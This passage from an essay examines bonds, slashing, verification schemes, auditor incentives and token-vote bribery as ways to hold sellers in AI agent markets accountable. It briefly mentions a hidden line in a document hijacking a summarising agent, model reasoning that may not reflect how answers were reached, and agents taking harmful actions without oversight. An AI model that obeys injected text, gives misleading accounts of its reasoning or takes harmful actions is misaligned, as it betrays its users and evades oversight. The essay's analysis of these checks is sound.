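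Slashing has therefore mostly punished what the first section called honest error. Two signatures can prove that a validator contradicted itself, but the proof is the same whether the operator is a thief or a technician who forgot to switch off a server. For this reason, Edgington thought the initial penalty was too harsh on small operators and argued for abolishing it. He also notes that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin defended slashing for double proposals as a way to discourage people from running a primary and a backup at once.

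Rated Network's figures give some support to the idea that operators learn. Operators with more than 5,000 validators account for 243 of the 573 slashings, but for only one in the latest two years, compared with 62 for solo stakers in the same period. The large operators may have reacted to the penalties or to angry customers, or they may have better software now.

### Why slashing is rare

A low count could mean that the penalty deters validators, that they have little reason to misbehave, or that the rules cover very little. All three probably play a part.

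Pectra provides a rough test of the first explanation. It cut the initial penalty by 99% and the total cost of an isolated offense, including missed rewards, by almost nine-tenths. In the 15 months before the upgrade, Ethereum slashed 70 validators, or between four and five a month, according to counts from Consensys and Helius. Between May 2025 and Rated Network's count at least ten months later, it slashed 89, or at most five a month excluding the 40 in September. The counts come from different trackers and a few months are weak evidence, but slashing evidently didn't surge after the penalty fell, as one would expect if most cases are accidents. The comparison is not evidence about coordinated attacks, for which the maximum penalty is still the entire stake.

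There is no record of anyone attempting such an attack on Ethereum. One possible reason is the 14.6 million ETH at risk. Other possible reasons are that a lone validator gains nothing by voting twice, the standard software won't do it, and a successful attack would probably ruin the price of the coin the attackers have staked.

Solana, another large blockchain, launched in March 2020 without automatic slashing. Helius, a company that builds on Solana, reported in an article with data to May 2025 that no validator there had ever lost stake as a punishment. Solana relied instead on "social slashing", in which the community could respond to an attack by agreeing to restart the network from a version of the ledger that removed the attacker's stake. In September 2022 the network went down after a validator's main and backup machines accidentally became active at the same time and produced conflicting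 blocks. Helius describes breaches of the voting rules as rare, since a validator would normally have to modify its software to commit one.

Years without automatic slashing didn't lead to a wave of double-signing on Solana, which counts against the view that only confiscation keeps validators honest. But most of the stake on a typical Solana validator belongs to other people, who can move it elsewhere if they lose confidence, so these validators have a lot of future business to lose (V in the deterrence condition). A seller of case summaries who can return tomorrow under a new name may have almost no future business at risk.

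Solana's developers nevertheless planned to introduce slashing in stages, starting with a program that only records proofs of duplicate blocks. Under the proposed penalties, offenders would lose nothing if they held less than about 1% of the total stake, 7.3% of their stake if they held 10%, and all of it if they held more than one-third. Ethereum would take 30% from offenders holding 10%. Because most of the stake is delegated, the losses would fall mainly on customers who had not signed any blocks. Helius lists alternatives, such as slashing only the operator's own money.

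The effect of the rules themselves is clearest on Cosmos, a family of blockchains that slash validators for being offline as well as for double-signing. Across 57 of these chains, Helius counted 12,143 slashings for downtime and only 111 for double-signing. Under the standard settings, a validator loses 0.01% of its stake for downtime. For double-signing, it loses 5% and is permanently removed. Some validators that want to close down switch off their machines and accept the 0.01% loss. Ethereum also penalises downtime but doesn't call it slashing, so its slashing count leaves out the most common fault.

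Ethereum's rules also miss some deliberate misconduct. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) examines validators who profit by skipping their turn to propose a block. Each block contributes to the random numbers that decide who proposes later, so a group that controls the last few slots of an epoch can withhold blocks to get a better draw. The offender signs nothing, so there are no conflicting signatures. An empty slot might equally be due to a power cut, and honest people who stake at home miss 1–2% of their turns.

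The paper proposes a penalty that depends on the pattern of misses. A miss early in an epoch would cost little or nothing, while several close together at the end would cost much more. The penalty needed to make manipulation unprofitable rises with the group's share of the stake, which the paper varies from 5% to 10%. This would spare most honest validators, but an unlucky one could still be penalized heavily if an outage caused several misses at the end of an epoch.

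A larger gap appeared in October 2026, when MetaMask, a wallet company that also runs validators, began withdrawing thousands of them from the network. *MetaMask Starts Ethereum Validator Exits After Staking Incident* (Jones, 2026) reports that their rewards had gone to an unexpected address. This harmed whoever was owed the rewards, but sending rewards to the wrong account is not among the four offenses, and a validator can do it while proposing and voting flawlessly.

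### EigenLayer and slashing for other services

EigenLayer, built by the company behind STAKESURE, is meant to extend slashing beyond a blockchain's own voting rules. People deposit ETH or other tokens, often ones that already represent staked ETH, and delegate them to operators. The operators use these deposits as their bond when they run services for third parties, such as carrying messages between blockchains. An agent marketplace could in principle be one of these services.

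For its first years on the live network, EigenLayer held deposits but could not confiscate them. Slashing went live on 17 April 2025. EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet*, the project's own announcement, reported 190 services in development, of which 40 were on the live network. Slashing was optional for all of them. A service that wants it writes its own conditions, and operators decide whether to accept them.

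An operator that accepts sets aside part of its stake for that service, and no other service can slash this part. This addresses the problem of one bond backing several jobs. EigenLayer's founder, Sreeram Kannan, told CoinDesk, in a report copied by cryptonewz (2025), that a service would know it had, for example, 10 million of stake "that is not double counted".

Slashing has been activated, but it is harder to establish how many services have adopted it. The announcement named two launch partners, the messaging company LayerZero and a network run by the infrastructure firm Infura, but both were still working with slashing on a test network. It gave no count of services that had enabled slashing in live operation. The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17* (2025) reported that another service, mev-commit, would not enable it for the time being. The 40 live services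 are therefore only potential users of slashing, and even those that have enabled it may never have slashed anyone.

One later slash appears in the ledger, but it didn't punish a fault. By then EigenLayer had added "redistribution", which lets a service send slashed money to an account of its choice instead of burning it. This was meant to compensate victims. EigenCloud's documentation warns that with this option "there is an incentive to slash user funds", and that stakers should weigh the higher rewards against that risk.

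On 29 March 2026, a service set up by the operator EigenYields slashed the stake that customers had delegated to EigenYields itself. In the forum thread *EigenYields Yield AVS slashed ~250M on March 29, 2026* (2026), a customer described depositing about 1.5 stETH, a token that represents staked ETH, worth some $3,570. He found out about the slash 35 days later, on 3 May, when he completed a withdrawal and received one wei, the smallest unit of ETH. Until then, EigenLayer's website had listed the full amount as available. The record he cited labels the transaction a withdrawal after slashing.

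EigenYields replied that this was a "planned allocation" of customers' tokens to its own vaults. It said it had announced the move on X on 13 April and that anyone could withdraw from 12 May. Some customers called it theft, but nobody, including EigenYields, suggested that the operator had broken a service's rules. The size of the slash is less certain than the fact that it happened. The thread's title puts it at "~250M", but the thread gives no unit. *Delegator Shield*, a proposal for an alert service, gives the figure in dollars, but the cited transaction confirms only one customer's loss.

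The contracts worked as designed. Ethereum requires two conflicting signatures before it takes any stake, whereas EigenLayer lets each service define a fault, so its records can prove that a slash happened but not that anyone deserved it. A principal who controlled the contract that judged his summarising agent could slash money that others had lent to the agent and send it to his own account. The stake securing such a service may still look impressive. Maldonado (2026), in *Restaking después de la fiebre*, reported in October that services built on reused stake still had very large deposits behind them but earned hardly any fees.

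### When the proof comes too late

Even a perfect proof cannot lead to slashing once the stake has been withdrawn. Helius describes how this could happen on Solana, which lists its block producers in advance, based on a snapshot of everyone's stake. A validator could start withdrawing its stake, remain on the list, receive the stake at the start of the next period and then produce conflicting blocks when it has nothing left to slash. The remedy is to keep the stake locked and subject to slashing for some days after it stops counting.

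Ethereum has such a delay. A validator that leaves voluntarily must pass through an exit queue and then wait about 27 more hours, according to Modali and Natale, which is ample time when most offenses are detected within two minutes. But this assumes that messages get through. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved in 2024 that an attacker who can exploit long network delays may break the ledger's consistency and withdraw before the evidence reaches everyone.

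Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, reach a similar result without any network delay. A slashing takes effect only when validators include the evidence in a final block, so the accused can leave it out if they control enough of the voting. Defenders of slashing usually argue that attackers would never get that far, because a validator looking for accomplices would have to sign conflicting blocks first and lose its stake.

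In their model, however, validators can look for accomplices without committing an offense. They state in advance that they would be willing to attack, and nobody signs anything conflicting unless enough others have said the same. If s is a validator's stake and ε its gain from a successful attack, the outcomes are:

- with too few volunteers, nothing happens and everyone gets 0;
- with enough volunteers, the attack succeeds, the group keeps the evidence out of the ledger until its members have withdrawn their stakes, and each gains ε.

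Nobody loses the stake s in either case, so joining is worthwhile for any positive ε, however large s is. In the deterrence condition, p is close to 1 for a validator acting alone but falls to 0 for a large enough group, and no finite bond can deter when p is 0. Chung and Liu-Zhang show that the result still holds under two obvious countermeasures, rewards for informers and a rule against volunteering, as long as the participants put up deposits with one another.

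The group has to be very large, with enough weight to decide which transactions enter the ledger. That is more than it takes to create two conflicting histories. The model also leaves out any fall in the price of the coin, which could cost the attackers more than they gained. And it covers only automatic slashing. Users could still agree to continue from a version of the ledger without the attackers' stake, as Solana's community could have done. Chung and Liu-Zhang call their construction idealized and accept that slashing may still discipline careless operators. They dispute the common claim that a blockchain with $100 billion at stake is therefore safe for applications worth a comparable amount.

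A single dishonest seller on an agent market can't keep evidence out of Ethereum's ledger, so the law firm's greater risk is discovering the fraud after the bond has been returned. It might learn that the archive review was faked only four months later, when an opposing lawyer looks up one of the rulings. If the contract returned the $14,000 bond two weeks after delivery, nothing would be left to take. A six-month lock-up would have been long enough. The result from *Too Late to Slash* would become relevant if the market ran on its own small blockchain and the principals selling there also held most of the validators' stake.

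## Checking whether an agent did the work

A faked summary leaves no pair of conflicting signatures, so someone has to check whether the agent did the job before a contract can slash the seller's bond or withhold its fee. They can run the job again, demand a cryptographic proof, demand a signed statement from the hardware, or ask someone to look at the result. The first three can establish that a particular program ran, but not that the summaries were good, which is a matter of judgment.

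### Running the job again

The law firm could hire a second operator to run the same model on the same rulings and compare the summaries. This works best for ordinary software, where the same input gives the same output. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with this randomness switched off, two machines may add up a long series of decimals in a different order, get slightly different totals and pick a different word, after which the rest of the text may differ too. A mismatch doesn't prove that the seller cheated. An agent's results may also differ because the web pages and databases it consults have changed since the first run.

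A market can reduce these differences by requiring everyone to use the same model version, software, random seed and type of chip. It can also accept results that are close enough. But a loose tolerance lets a seller pass off a cheaper model as the one it promised, and a tight one rejects results from honest sellers. Qazi considered this situation the hardest to deter with penalties.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a system for training a model on many participants' computers. Validators check randomly assigned participants by repeating their calculations, and participants don't know when they are being monitored. The work is numerical, so it is easier to compare than prose.

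Repeating a whole job costs about as much as doing it, which is $8,000 for the archive review. Repeating a random 5% would cost $400 and would still expose a seller who had faked everything. But if the agreed model misreads a ruling, the second copy will probably misread it too. If a hidden line on the page for ruling 212 hijacks the agent, it may also hijack the copy, and the check will then confirm the bad result.

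To save money, a market can accept every result unless somebody disputes it within a challenge period of, say, a week. Truebit, a system that Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed in 2017, lets a smart contract settle these disputes without repeating the whole job. The seller and the challenger compare their records at the halfway point of the computation. If the records match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed section until a single step is left, which takes about 40 rounds for a computation of a trillion steps. The contract then performs that step itself, which shows who was wrong.

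Undisputed jobs cost almost nothing extra, although the seller has to wait for its money. The method requires honest machines to get exactly the same result at every step, so the market would need a version of the model that produces identical numbers everywhere. Somebody also has to re-run the job to find out whether there is anything to dispute.

### Proofs and sealed hardware

A cryptographic proof makes it possible to check the work without repeating it. The seller publishes a fingerprint of its model in advance and, for each job, supplies a proof that the model produced the output from the given input. A contract can verify the proof quickly, and the seller can keep the model secret. However, producing the proof usually takes far more computing than running the model, which is hard to justify for a job as small as a ten-cent summary.

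Hardware attestation, the signed statement from a chip's sealed area, adds much less overhead to running the model. But the buyer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defenses against a seller with physical access to the machine. The statement covers only what happens inside the sealed area, so it can't be used to verify answers the agent gets from another company's model.

Both methods are useful against some kinds of cheating. If the contract names a model and requires it to process the full text of all 300 rulings, a valid proof rules out summaries written from the titles. But if the contract doesn't specify the program, a seller could run one that reads only the titles and still produce a valid proof. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a network of paid auditors, makes a similar point about research on proofs for machine learning, which has concentrated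 on whether a computation was correct and not on whether the reasoning was sound. A proof also doesn't show that an action was harmless, because a hijacked agent may be running exactly the promised model on an attacker's text.

### An evaluator who releases the money

For work that needs judgment, Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose naming a judge in advance. The standard, still a draft in late November 2026, works as follows:

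1. The client creates a job with a description, a deadline and the address of an evaluator. It can choose the seller then or later.
2. The client locks the payment in a contract.
3. The seller submits its work, usually as a digital fingerprint of a file stored elsewhere.
4. The evaluator approves the work, and the contract pays the seller, or rejects it, and the contract refunds the client.

Once the money is locked, the client can't take it back on its own, which protects a seller who has started work. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund, and a seller that delivered 300 excellent summaries would get nothing. The client may also appoint itself as evaluator, and could then read the summaries and refuse to pay. The evaluator can also be another contract, such as one that verifies a cryptographic proof.

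Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can "complete or reject arbitrarily", and the standard provides no appeal. They suggest using reputation or stake to keep evaluators honest on valuable jobs, but leave both to whoever builds the market. Their sample code pays evaluators only when they approve the work, which gives them a reason to be lenient. With a 5% fee, the evaluator of a $9,000 archive review would earn $450 for approving it and nothing for rejecting it. The written standard doesn't require this fee rule.

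In the *ERC-8183* forum thread, someone who had run a similar system since December 2025 wrote that most of the complexity is in the evaluator. For research and creative work, his team needed many attempts to build a reliable one, and it now uses an AI system. A company selling AI evaluation tested three models from different developers on 100 prompts. The models disagreed on only one of 50 clear cases but on 10 of 50 borderline ones. The company wrote the borderline prompts itself. Two of the models were also almost equally strict, so the panel was less varied than it looked. Even when all three models agreed, they could have been wrong because of a shared blind spot.

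Another contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion proposed drawing evaluators at random, in proportion to their stake, so that a client couldn't pick a friend. Evaluators would have to wait before taking cases and would lose stake for consistently bad decisions. The contributor noted that this works only if the loss exceeds what an evaluator could gain from a bribe. One service described in the thread charges a fixed fee per evaluation, which would remove the bias towards approval if it also collects the fee for rejections. The service was still on a test network and did not yet require stake.

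### The inspection game

Judgment also costs money. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, a longer version of the auditing proposal, give these estimates:

| Auditor | Cost per check | Assumed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | $0.001–0.01 | 0% |
| Language model | $0.01–0.10 | 5% |
| Human expert | $1–10 | 30% |

Humans have the highest error rate partly because they get the hardest cases. A human check would cost 10 to 100 times as much as a ten-cent summary, so a market can afford only occasional checks. Checkers then decide how often to look based on what they expect to find.

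Suppose a job costs the seller $20 to do honestly. If the seller fakes it and nobody checks, it gains $20. If somebody does check, the seller loses $200 in bond and future business, for a net loss of $180. The checker pays $2 to inspect a job and receives $100 for catching a fake:

| | Checker inspects | Checker doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Seller fakes the job | Seller −$180, checker +$98 | Seller +$20, checker $0 |
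| Seller does the job | Seller $0, checker −$2 | Seller $0, checker $0 |

Game theorists call this an inspection game. If no seller ever cheated, checkers would lose $2 on every inspection and stop looking. Sellers could then cheat safely, which would make inspections profitable again. The two sides balance when neither can do better by changing its behavior. Let q be the share of jobs that sellers fake, c the cost of an inspection and r the reward for catching a fake. Checkers break even when

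q × r = c, so q = c/r = $2/$100 = 2%

If x is the share of jobs that checkers inspect, sellers break even when

(1 − x) × $20 = x × $180, so x = 10%

Out of 1,000 jobs, sellers fake 20. Checkers inspect 100 jobs and catch two of the fakes, which leaves 18 customers with worthless work.

A market might respond by raising the bond, so that a caught seller loses $400 instead of $200. Sellers then break even on faking when checkers inspect 5% of jobs. But c/r hasn't changed, so sellers still fake 2% of jobs. Checkers now catch one of the 20 fakes, and one more customer is cheated than before. In the deterrence condition for bonds, S + V ≥ G/p, the chance of punishment p is fixed, but here p falls as the bond rises, until cheating breaks even again.

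Cheating falls only if checking becomes cheaper or the checker's reward rises. If the reward doubles to $200 when the bond doubles, sellers fake 1% of jobs. Paying checkers a share of the confiscated bond would link the two automatically, but it would also invite false complaints and self-reporting, as paying victims from the bond does. Some customers have their own reasons to check. A law firm, for example, would pay to avoid the embarrassment of citing a faked summary in court, which has the same effect as a larger reward.

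A market could also order its checkers to inspect a random 11% of jobs, whatever they expect to find. Cheating would then lose money on average, and sellers who cared only about money would stop cheating. But it would be hard to make sure that the checkers obey, because if nobody cheats, a diligent checker and one who approves everything unread will file identical reports.

Truebit plants errors to make inspection worthwhile. At random times, the protocol instructs an honest seller to submit a wrong answer, protects that seller from any penalty, and pays a jackpot to whoever finds the error. Suppose a market plants errors in 1% of jobs and pays $300 for each one found. An inspection then earns $3 on average and costs $2, so inspecting every job is profitable even if no seller ever cheats, and anyone who did cheat would almost certainly be caught.

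The jackpots cost an average of $3 per job, which customers would have to fund through fees. That is a negligible addition to a $9,000 archive review but thirty times the price of a ten-cent summary. Truebit also reduces each payment when several checkers claim the same jackpot, so that one checker gains nothing by posing as two. Checkers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones. Any wrong number can serve as a planted error in a computation, but checkers of legal summaries might learn to spot the kinds of mistake the market usually plants and miss everything else. A seller who knows that its answer is a plant could also tip off an accomplice.

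### Copied scores on Bittensor

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI services, is a large real-world test of paying people to check such work. It consists of subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or images. "Miners" perform the task, and validators score them. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, which shared new tokens worth about $1.2 million a day. Validators and miners each receive 41% of these tokens, or roughly $490,000 a day.

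The protocol pays validators according to how closely their scores for miners agree, because it has no measure of how good the miners' work is. For each miner, it takes the median score, weighted by validators' stake, and ignores any part of a score above that median.

Suppose three validators with equal stakes each divide 100 points between two miners, as 50–50, 60–40 and 70–30. The medians are 60 and 40. Only 90 of the 50–50 validator's points count, because the protocol ignores the 10 points above the median that it gave the second miner. The 70–30 validator also has 90 points that count. A fourth validator that did no work and copied the medians would have all 100 count. So would the 60–40 validator, but an honest validator is unlikely to match the median for every miner.

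Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the organization behind the network, shows that under simplifying assumptions a validator earns the most in any given round by reporting exactly the consensus. Validators could estimate the consensus because everyone's scores were public. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide last updated in August 2026, many large validators copied the consensus this way and earned more per staked token than any single honest validator. They also saved the cost of testing miners. In the inspection game, that cost is c, and an honest validator paid it without receiving any extra reward for catching a bad miner.

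Concentrated stake makes the consensus easier to control. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analyzed more than 6.6 million daily records from 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts could together control a majority. Such a group could set the consensus median, and an honest validator who disagreed with it would lose income.

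Lui and Sun also found that rewards correlated much more strongly with stake than with performance. For validators, the correlation with stake was between 0.80 and 0.95 in most subnets, compared with about 0.50 for performance. For miners, it was 0.50 to 0.80 for stake and 0.10 to 0.30 for performance. The protocol pays validators in proportion to their stake, which partly explains their result. More importantly, "performance" here means scores from other validators or agreement with them, so a perfect copier would count as an excellent validator. Lui and Sun's proposal to pay more for performance could therefore reward copying. They also propose capping the stake that counts for any one account, which would make collusion harder unless large holders split their stake among several accounts.

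Bittensor's main defense against score copying is to have validators submit their scores in encrypted form, which the protocol reveals only after a delay. A copier then has only old scores, which will differ from the consensus if miners' performance has changed in the meantime. Opentensor tested this by replaying about two days of historical scores from 30 subnets, with a simulated copier holding 5% of the stake in each. In 20 subnets, a delay of up to about a day was enough to make the copier earn less than the median validator. In the other 10, no delay in the test was long enough.

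Even where it worked, the effect was modest. In five subnets, the copier still earned about 95% of the median. Opentensor estimated that copying would stop being worthwhile only below 82%, because a copier that instead delegated its tokens to an honest validator would pay an 18% commission. No subnet brought the copier's earnings down that far. The comparison also leaves out the cost of testing miners, which only honest validators pay. Long delays also slow the recognition of good new miners and may push some out of the subnet before they can prove themselves.

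Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates the launch of a later version of hidden scoring to December 2024. Lui and Sun's data end about two months later, so they provide little evidence of its effect. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reports a staking firm's claim that copiers and honest validators now earn almost the same return. The firm, which had a service to promote, gave part of the credit to its own system for distributing stake. If the claim is true, copiers have lost their advantage in rewards but are still better off because they do no testing. Bittensor concedes in its guide that where miners' rankings hardly change, "nothing can prevent weight copying". This would be a problem in a market for case summaries if the same few sellers were the best every week.

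### TRUST and the slashing of auditors

The TRUST proposal adds slashing for bad checkers. Its auditors examine an AI system's written reasoning as well as its answer. Huang and colleagues illustrate why with two models that calculate a patient's stroke risk. Both get the correct score of 2, but one has confused the patient's age with his weight and inferred high blood pressure from an unrelated blood test. Auditors who checked only the answers would miss these errors. But written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A dishonest seller could also have a model write a tidy explanation afterwards.

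The system splits the reasoning into segments and sends each one to programs, language models or human experts. Auditors commit to their votes before they can see anyone else's. A segment passes if auditors holding about two-thirds of the stake on the panel approve it. The contract treats a human auditor's vote as correct if it matches the consensus. An auditor who votes against the consensus may lose stake, with a probability that depends on its reputation r, a number from 0 to 1 that rises with every matching vote:

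p(slash) = p(min) + (p(max) − p(min)) × (1 − r)

In Huang and colleagues' example, a matching vote earns 6 units and a slash costs 8. The chance of a slash after a mismatch ranges from 20% for the best reputation to 50% for the worst. An honest auditor who is wrong 30% of the time therefore earns at least

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0 units per segment

An auditor who always votes against the consensus loses 4 units per segment at the highest slashing rate. Over a day of 1,440 segments, an honest auditor is almost certain to make a profit and this one to lose money.

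But an auditor who wants to save effort would approve everything. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70–85% of reasoning segments are correct, so this auditor would match an accurate consensus 70–85% of the time. Under the same payoffs and the harshest slashing rate, the auditor would earn between 3.0 and 4.5 units, at least as much as an honest auditor, without checking anything. The auditor's reputation would also be at least as good, since an honest auditor matches the consensus only 70% of the time. If most of a panel approves everything, an auditor who reports a real error votes against the consensus and may be slashed for it.

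Huang and colleagues recognize the problem and, like Truebit, propose planting known errors, but at several levels of difficulty. Under the ordinary payoffs, planted errors would have to make up about 18% of all segments to lower a lazy auditor's success rate from 85% to 70%. Fewer would be needed if the penalty for missing one were heavier. Opentensor suggests penalties proportional to 1/p, where p is the share of tests that are planted, but leaves the idea for future work.

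Opentensor also describes a payment rule that doesn't require known answers. The rule pays two auditors for agreeing about the same piece of work and deducts an amount for agreeing about different pieces. Someone who approves everything agrees equally often in both comparisons and earns nothing on average, so an auditor has to distinguish good work from bad to make money.

Huang and colleagues tested the auditing on 200 samples of reasoning with known errors. TRUST judged 72.4% correctly, against 68.7% for a majority vote of language models and 67.7% for the best single model. When the researchers flipped 20% of the votes to simulate corrupt auditors, TRUST fell to 63.4% and the majority vote to 61.4%. By these figures, TRUST's lead over the majority vote shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0, although the paper describes it as widening with corruption.

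In a second test, designed to measure bias, TRUST's accuracy was 34.1%. One model used alone scored 60.9%, although it strongly favored its own reasoning over another model's. In a third test, 15 doctoral students worked with automated auditors on ten school-level math problems. The combined system outscored the students alone, 0.89 to 0.77, on a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms, but ten problems are too few to establish much.

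An accuracy of 72.4% would be a poor basis for slashing sellers. Suppose a market used such a system to judge the archive review, and the system was equally accurate on good and bad work. It would punish 72.4% of fakes and 27.6% of honest jobs. Faking the review would raise a seller's chance of punishment by only 44.8 percentage points, so the bond would have to be about $15,900 to deter it. An honest seller would lose almost $4,400 of that bond, on average, on a job that earns $1,000.

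Huang and colleagues report that, in a test of agents on web and computer tasks, TRUST cut the rate of harmful actions from 8.2% to 0.4% and raised the success rate from 67.3% to 71.8%, with 8.3% overhead. Agents had to get approval before actions such as deleting a file or transferring money, so the system could prevent harm instead of punishing it later. The comparison was with agents that had no oversight, so it doesn't show whether auditors with stake at risk do this better than a single reviewer without any.

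## Letting token holders judge disputed cases

In the TRUST proposal and others like it, a panel of auditors judges disputed faults by majority vote. Some blockchain systems open the panel to anyone who stakes enough of the system's own token. The two best known are UMA, which settles disputed bets for the prediction market Polymarket, and Kleros, which draws small juries at random from its stakers. The law firm could take its complaint about the $9,000 archive review to either, and the verdict would determine what happens to the seller's $14,000 bond.

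### How UMA settles a claim

UMA accepts a claim as true unless somebody challenges it. UMA's *FAQs* and UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a guide to its voting system, describe the steps:

1. Someone posts a claim, such as "the seller faked the summaries", together with a bond.
2. For a set period, usually between two hours and two days, anyone can dispute the claim by posting a bond of their own. If nobody does, the claim stands.
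3. A disputed claim goes to people who have staked UMA tokens. They have 24 hours to submit their votes in scrambled form and another 24 to reveal them.
4. An answer wins if at least 65% of all staked tokens back it and at least 5 million tokens take part. Otherwise the question moves to another round, and voters can delete it after four failed rounds.
5. The losing side forfeits its bond, and a successful challenger receives half of the claimant's. Stakers who backed the losing answer, or didn't vote, lose 0.1% of their stake to those who backed the winner.

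None of these steps checks the verdict against the facts. UMA relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose independently because they expect others to choose it too. If the truth is the most obvious answer, voters who want to match the others will choose it. But they earn the reward for matching even if the answer is false, and UMA itself describes them as "incentivized to vote with the majority".

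Suppose a voter with $10,000 at stake loses $10 if she votes against the majority. She has checked some of the law firm's rulings and is 90% sure that the seller faked the summaries. But she thinks there is a 70% chance that the other voters, who have seen only the seller's polished defence, will find for the seller. An honest vote would cost her $7 on average, and a vote for the seller would cost $3. If she cares only about the money, she should have studied the other voters instead of the rulings. Avoiding a $10 penalty isn't worth the time it takes to read even ten rulings.

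The penalty adds up for anyone who often disagrees. UMA chose 0.1% in 2023 so that a staker who missed every vote would lose about as much as staking paid. Votes have since become far more frequent. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an article in Barron's, counted 354 votes on Polymarket bets in March 2026, more than eleven a day. At 0.1% each, missing all of them would have cost about 30% of a stake in one month. A voter on the losing side of one vote in twenty would have lost about 1.8%, while staking pays roughly 17% a year, or 1.4% a month. (Her share of other people's penalties would make up some of the difference.)

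Scrambling the votes is meant to stop voters from copying each other, but they debate openly on the chat service Discord. One Polymarket bet was on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. According to Devor, a holder with roughly 10% of the vote announced a "Yes" on Discord, and the market's odds of a "Yes" rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then published a clarification that credible reports didn't agree that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the bet resolved to "No". They may have found the clarification persuasive, or may have expected everyone else to follow it.

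### A bribe that may cost nothing

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described an attack that exploits voters' incentive to match the majority, and credited the idea to Andrew Miller. Each voter earns P for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises to pay slightly more than P (P + ε) to anyone who votes for the false answer and loses. If the false answer wins, the attacker pays nothing.

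Suppose P is $10 and the seller did fake the archive review. The seller puts money into a contract that will pay $11 to everyone who votes "genuine", but only if "faked" wins. A voter then faces these payoffs:

| | You vote "faked" | You vote "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "faked" | $10 | $11 |
| Most others vote "genuine" | $0 | $10 |

Voting "genuine" pays more in both rows. A voter who is certain the bribe will fail should still take it, because the seller bears the risk. If all voters reason this way, "genuine" wins unanimously and the seller gets its money back. Hiding the votes at first doesn't help, because the contract can check them once voters reveal them.

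Buterin considered several defences. In one, each round of voting decides who deserved a reward in the round before, so the attacker has to corrupt every later round too. But if the attacker actually pays for one round in the distant future, voters in earlier rounds will expect that result and have a reason to go along. In another, voters agree to split their votes so that the true answer narrowly wins and nearly half of them collect the bribe. But each voter on the truthful side could earn more by switching to the bribed side, and if they all switch, the true answer loses.

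Larger deposits deter the attack better. If voters in the minority also lose a deposit D, the attacker must promise more than P + D. Buterin favoured an idea from Paul Sztorc in which the loss grows as the vote becomes more evenly divided, until a side that barely loses forfeits everything. The attack still costs nothing if it succeeds, but only someone who could afford to replace a huge stake can make the promise credible.

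UMA's flat 0.1% penalty provides little of this protection. Suppose 20 million tokens are staked, worth $10.2 million at the 51 cents that Devor reported in May. If the true answer wins with 65% of the stake, voters holding at most 35% can claim the bribe. They would need about 0.15% of their stake to cover the penalty and the share of penalties they would have received by voting with the winners. If the bribe failed, the attacker would owe them about $5,500, plus a little extra.

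A holder might refuse a bribe because a corrupt verdict would lower the token's price. This reason is weaker for small holders because their votes hardly affect the result and they bear little of the loss. Newman (2023) similarly proved in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that dividing power among many blockchain miners can make a majority cheaper to bribe. A holder with a tenth of all tokens has much more to lose, so concentrated voting offers some protection from such bribes, but it also makes it easier for a few holders to agree on a verdict.

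Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin-style mining has the same weakness and has survived anyway, perhaps because some participants are altruistic and attackers can't be sure of winning. He thought token votes might also work in practice without being sound in theory.

### What a false verdict would cost

For a verdict to be safe from a buyer who cares only about money, corrupting the vote has to cost more than the false verdict is worth. If an attacker needs N tokens, their price falls by d dollars after the attack, and the attacker gains G, the condition is

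N × d > G

Nethermind's *UMA Protocol* gives UMA's original security condition, that 51% of the tokens must cost more than the profit from corrupting the vote. This condition assumes that the tokens are worthless after an attack. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* calls that assumption "probably not entirely true", since attackers could sell the tokens for something. UMA therefore makes stakers wait seven days to withdraw, so that the price can fall before attackers can sell.

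UMA says an attacker would have to acquire 65% of all tokens. The whole supply was worth about $46 million in May, so that would cost $30 million. But UMA's technical guide sets the threshold at 65% of *staked* tokens. If 20 million are staked, holders of 13 million, worth $6.6 million, can decide any case. An outsider would have to buy about 37 million, because newly staked tokens raise the total. That would cost $19 million, or more if the purchases pushed up the price. If the price halved after the attack, the outsider would lose $9.5 million and the existing holders $3.3 million.

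These sums have to be compared with the size of the bets, which can be very large. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported a dispute in June over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. The $345 million is trading volume, which counts a share every time it changes hands, so it overstates what an attacker could win. A winning share pays $1, so someone who buys the false answer at 11 cents gains 89 cents per share if it wins. To gain $9.5 million, the outsider would need nearly 11 million such shares, and buying that many would drive up their price.

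The same stake also has to protect every dispute at once. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, citing Bloomberg, reports that UMA settled 230 disputes in April 2026, on contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume. An attacker could bet on several of them in the same week, but the token's price would collapse only once. The bond that backed twenty archive reviews had the same weakness.

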